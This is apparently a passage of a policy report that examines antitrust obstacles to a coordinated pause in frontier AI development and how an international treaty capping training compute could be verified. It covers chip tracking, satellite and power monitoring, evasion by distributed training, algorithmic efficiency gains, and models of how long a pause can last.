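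The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed four versions of a scheme in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause, and Felstead assessed each one.

| Version | How it works | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses if its own model or a rival's fails | Uncertain, because one company's failure still restricts another's output |
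| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract with one another | High |
| Legal requirement | The law orders companies to pause | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Of the first three versions of the pause, the one most likely to be kept is also the most likely to be illegal. A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties make cheating harder, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

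The consumers who sued in September have much less evidence. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on press reports and executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

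The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and courts have held that rivals do not break section 1 merely by watching and imitating one another. According to press reports, the executives' replies to Amodei included no date or rate for a slowdown. Even if the case fails, other companies may hesitate to ask publicly for permission.

### Ways round the problem

A law ordering developers to pause would be the surest solution, but Congress has not passed one. Congress could instead permit companies to cooperate, and Felstead describes two existing laws that it could copy or amend. One, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss for partners who notify the government. However, it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for safety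 pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

The other model is a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier AI models. It would let one company warn another about a dangerous capability, but it covers only "information or assistance", so it might not protect a promise to stop.

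The government could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and are writing new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines presumed that cooperation was lawful if the partners held at most 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. An effective AI pause has to include nearly every leading developer, so it would fail both tests, and the new guidelines would need to treat safety separately.

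Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, through a procedure called a business review. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. A favourable reply would reassure the companies, but the department could later change its mind, and states and consumers could still sue.

Amodei also wanted the government to mediate between companies. Mediation alone would probably not protect them from antitrust claims, since an agreement is not lawful just because an official hosted the meeting. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect them more, but only if the president wanted the agreement. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements with industry that serve national defence, and companies that carry out an approved agreement may have a defence against antitrust claims.

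The present administration does not seem to want to grant AI companies an antitrust exemption. When they asked Congress and regulators for a broad one so that they could slow down together, the administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and exemptions at the same time. Critics of the industry agree with the administration. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

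Independent experts mostly oppose an exemption too, but for different reasons. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of competition specialists. Most thought existing law could distinguish real safety work from collusion, and many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition, in which case guidance could not make a pause lawful if it clearly reduced competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller is more optimistic and argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

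The law leaves companies the most room to cooperate when each stays free to release what it likes. Felstead thinks they could probably legally test one another's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, and develop common tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The legal risk increases if companies also reveal future prices or release dates. Such cooperation would not stop a race, but it could give rivals the common measures of danger that a pause would need.

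An American exemption would not protect companies from European law. Europe's top competition official sees competition as a way to reduce AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If governments agreed on a pause by treaty and each ordered its own companies to comply, the companies would not be conspiring, but the governments would have to check on one another.

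### What a treaty would have to check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted such a treaty, with the United States and China at its head. Its limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- It bans new training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
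- Further training of models that already exist may use no more than 10^23 operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments must restrict research that would advance frontier AI or make the treaty harder to verify.

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model like DeepSeek-R1 from scratch. That Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

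Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they admit the political will did not exist. They also accept that it would give up the American lead, could expose company secrets and could help authoritarian governments watch their citizens. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which campaigns for a halt, so their confidence needs checking against other reviews.

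Inspectors would have to know where the chips and data centres are, what each site is training, which models companies use only internally, and what researchers are working on. No single method covers all of this.

| Method | Readiness | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of every AI chip from factory to disposal | Proposed; researchers already publish estimates of who owns the chips | Very few companies can make advanced chips | Companies have already sold millions |
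| Satellite pictures | Exist; researchers have a prototype program that picks out data centres | Need no permission from the country below | Unreliable for small sites |
| Electricity records | Exist, but their use in a treaty is only proposed | Chips need a large, steady supply of power | Other businesses have similar patterns of use |
| On-site inspections | Exist for nuclear and chemical treaties; proposed for AI | Inspectors can have a site switched off if they are unsure | Inspectors must know about the site |
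| Sensors on cables and power supplies | Proposed | Do not rely on the chip to report honestly | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Reporting by the chip itself | Early development | Could replace many visits | Owners might tamper with it |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Proposed | Exposes false declarations | Cannot expose undeclared runs |
| Interviews | Exist under the chemical weapons treaty | Few people have the skills for frontier research | People can lie |
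| Rewards for whistleblowers | Exist in finance; proposed for AI | Can expose what no sensor would detect | A state can threaten informants and their families |

### One training run in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit, on 30,000 chips. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's maximum. Together they do

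30,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second.

The run therefore takes 10^26 / (1.2 × 10^19), or about 8.3 million seconds. That is 96 days.

An inspector who visited the site every six months could miss the whole run. The electricity use would be easier to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so this run would draw about 30. A site using that much power needs unusually large cooling equipment for its floor area. The paper cites a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite pictures but missed all four below that level.

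The developer could try to avoid attention by using fewer chips, but the run would then take much longer. With 16 chips, the most the treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, it would take about 495 years. Even a run of 10^24 operations would take about five years. The cap therefore works well as long as developers cannot combine separate groups of chips and training a model does not come to require fewer operations.

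### Chips that nobody has counted

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement. They think governments could track new chips because few companies help make them. For example, only three produce the special memory the chips need. Governments could also control known data centres, because inspectors could have a site's power cut if they could not tell what it was doing. In their view, detecting undeclared sites would be much harder.

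Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It located the sites of just 15%, though it looked only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were like the ones in the example, they could support 33 such runs at once.

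A site with 10,000 or more H100s is usually detectable if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The 30,000-chip run is within that range, so satellites would probably find it in a commercial data centre but might miss it in a disguised military one.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A hidden site also needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. But Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether verification was technically possible. They did not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly, or whether either would let foreign inspectors in.

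### What the known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that both sides vet devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips, while separate sensors measure the power each chip uses. Anyone cheating would then have to falsify two independent records consistently.

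Another approach would restrict training without monitoring it. Chips need to exchange enormous amounts of data during a large training run but much less to run a finished model, so inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method as relatively promising, but says that AI verification research is at an early stage and that some of the work will take a long time.

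If chips reported their own activity, inspectors could visit less often. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on this yet. An owner whose chips nobody can find could refuse to install the reporting software. Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore begin by giving inspectors constant physical access to the chips.

Models that companies use only internally are a separate problem, because a developer could finish training a powerful model before the pause and then secretly use it to design a better one. Fudenberg and Koh showed that hidden progress can make cheating worthwhile. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to prevent training, and they acknowledge that controlling the use of finished models would be more invasive. They therefore want the pause to start before anyone has trained a model that can automate AI research. Now that AI does a growing share of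 that research, their treaty might already need the more invasive controls.

Inspectors inside the companies could provide some of them. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The embedded evaluators at AI companies have a similar role, though companies invite them and can limit what they publish. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including resident auditors and an AI program that would read all of a company's code but report only violations, so that trade secrets stayed private. Inspectors would need to be sure that the program saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

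### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A limit on training operations weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. The table applies that rate to the 96-day run, assuming the chips do not improve.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 96-day run | Power |
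|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 | 30 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 | 0.1 megawatts |

After a little over one year, the site is too small for satellites to find reliably. After a little over four years, the run no longer breaks the limit of 10^24. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but would then have to look for ever smaller sites. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, at most about 1,300 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts.

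Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The threefold rate is an average from before AI did much of the research. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run within the treaty's limit could match the original after only two years.

A developer could also split one training run among many sites. If it divided 30,000 chips among 300 sites, each site would have 100 chips, use about 0.1 megawatts, and fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Each site would still break the treaty's 16-chip rule, but inspectors would have to find it. The developer would need 1,875 sites to keep each one to 16 chips. Even then the run would break the rule, because the treaty counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are.

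Splitting a run also creates problems for the cheat. The sites must exchange data over slower connections, which makes training less efficient and may leave a trace, and more people have to know about the project. Chip records would still be useful, because 30,000 missing chips are as noticeable in the accounts when they are spread across 300 buildings as when they are in one. However, records of new chips would not reveal the ones already missing, and Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer graphics chips out of their analysis.

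Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting halt has to restrict research as well as computing power. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such a restriction would also be hard to verify. In the 2026 paper, Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half the new methods in two well-known models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small worldwide.

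Scher is more optimistic about detecting the research that matters most. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas work at scale. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so interviewing them is practical. Whistleblowers can help too. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and anyone can copy a small one to an ordinary computer. Inspectors could monitor an AI system more closely than a person without invading anyone's privacy, but only if they knew where it was.

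### How much time a discovery would leave

Inspectors must detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, a follower that waited two years before cheating would need only 5.7 months.

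The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause last 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. At the original cost, the pause can last 25.5 months if both sides do verified safety research during it, because the research makes cooperation worth more and cheating worth less.

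These figures depend on invented costs and benefits, but they suggest that making monitoring cheaper could matter as much as making it more accurate. They also cast doubt on long pauses. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, longer than any of Gan's limits, and Scher and colleagues want the option of continuing a pause for decades.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while development is paused. The treaty proposal includes limits on chip production, which could stop this growth from shortening the catch-up time. Governments would still have to enforce the restrictions on research, because better algorithms would help a cheat just as more chips would.
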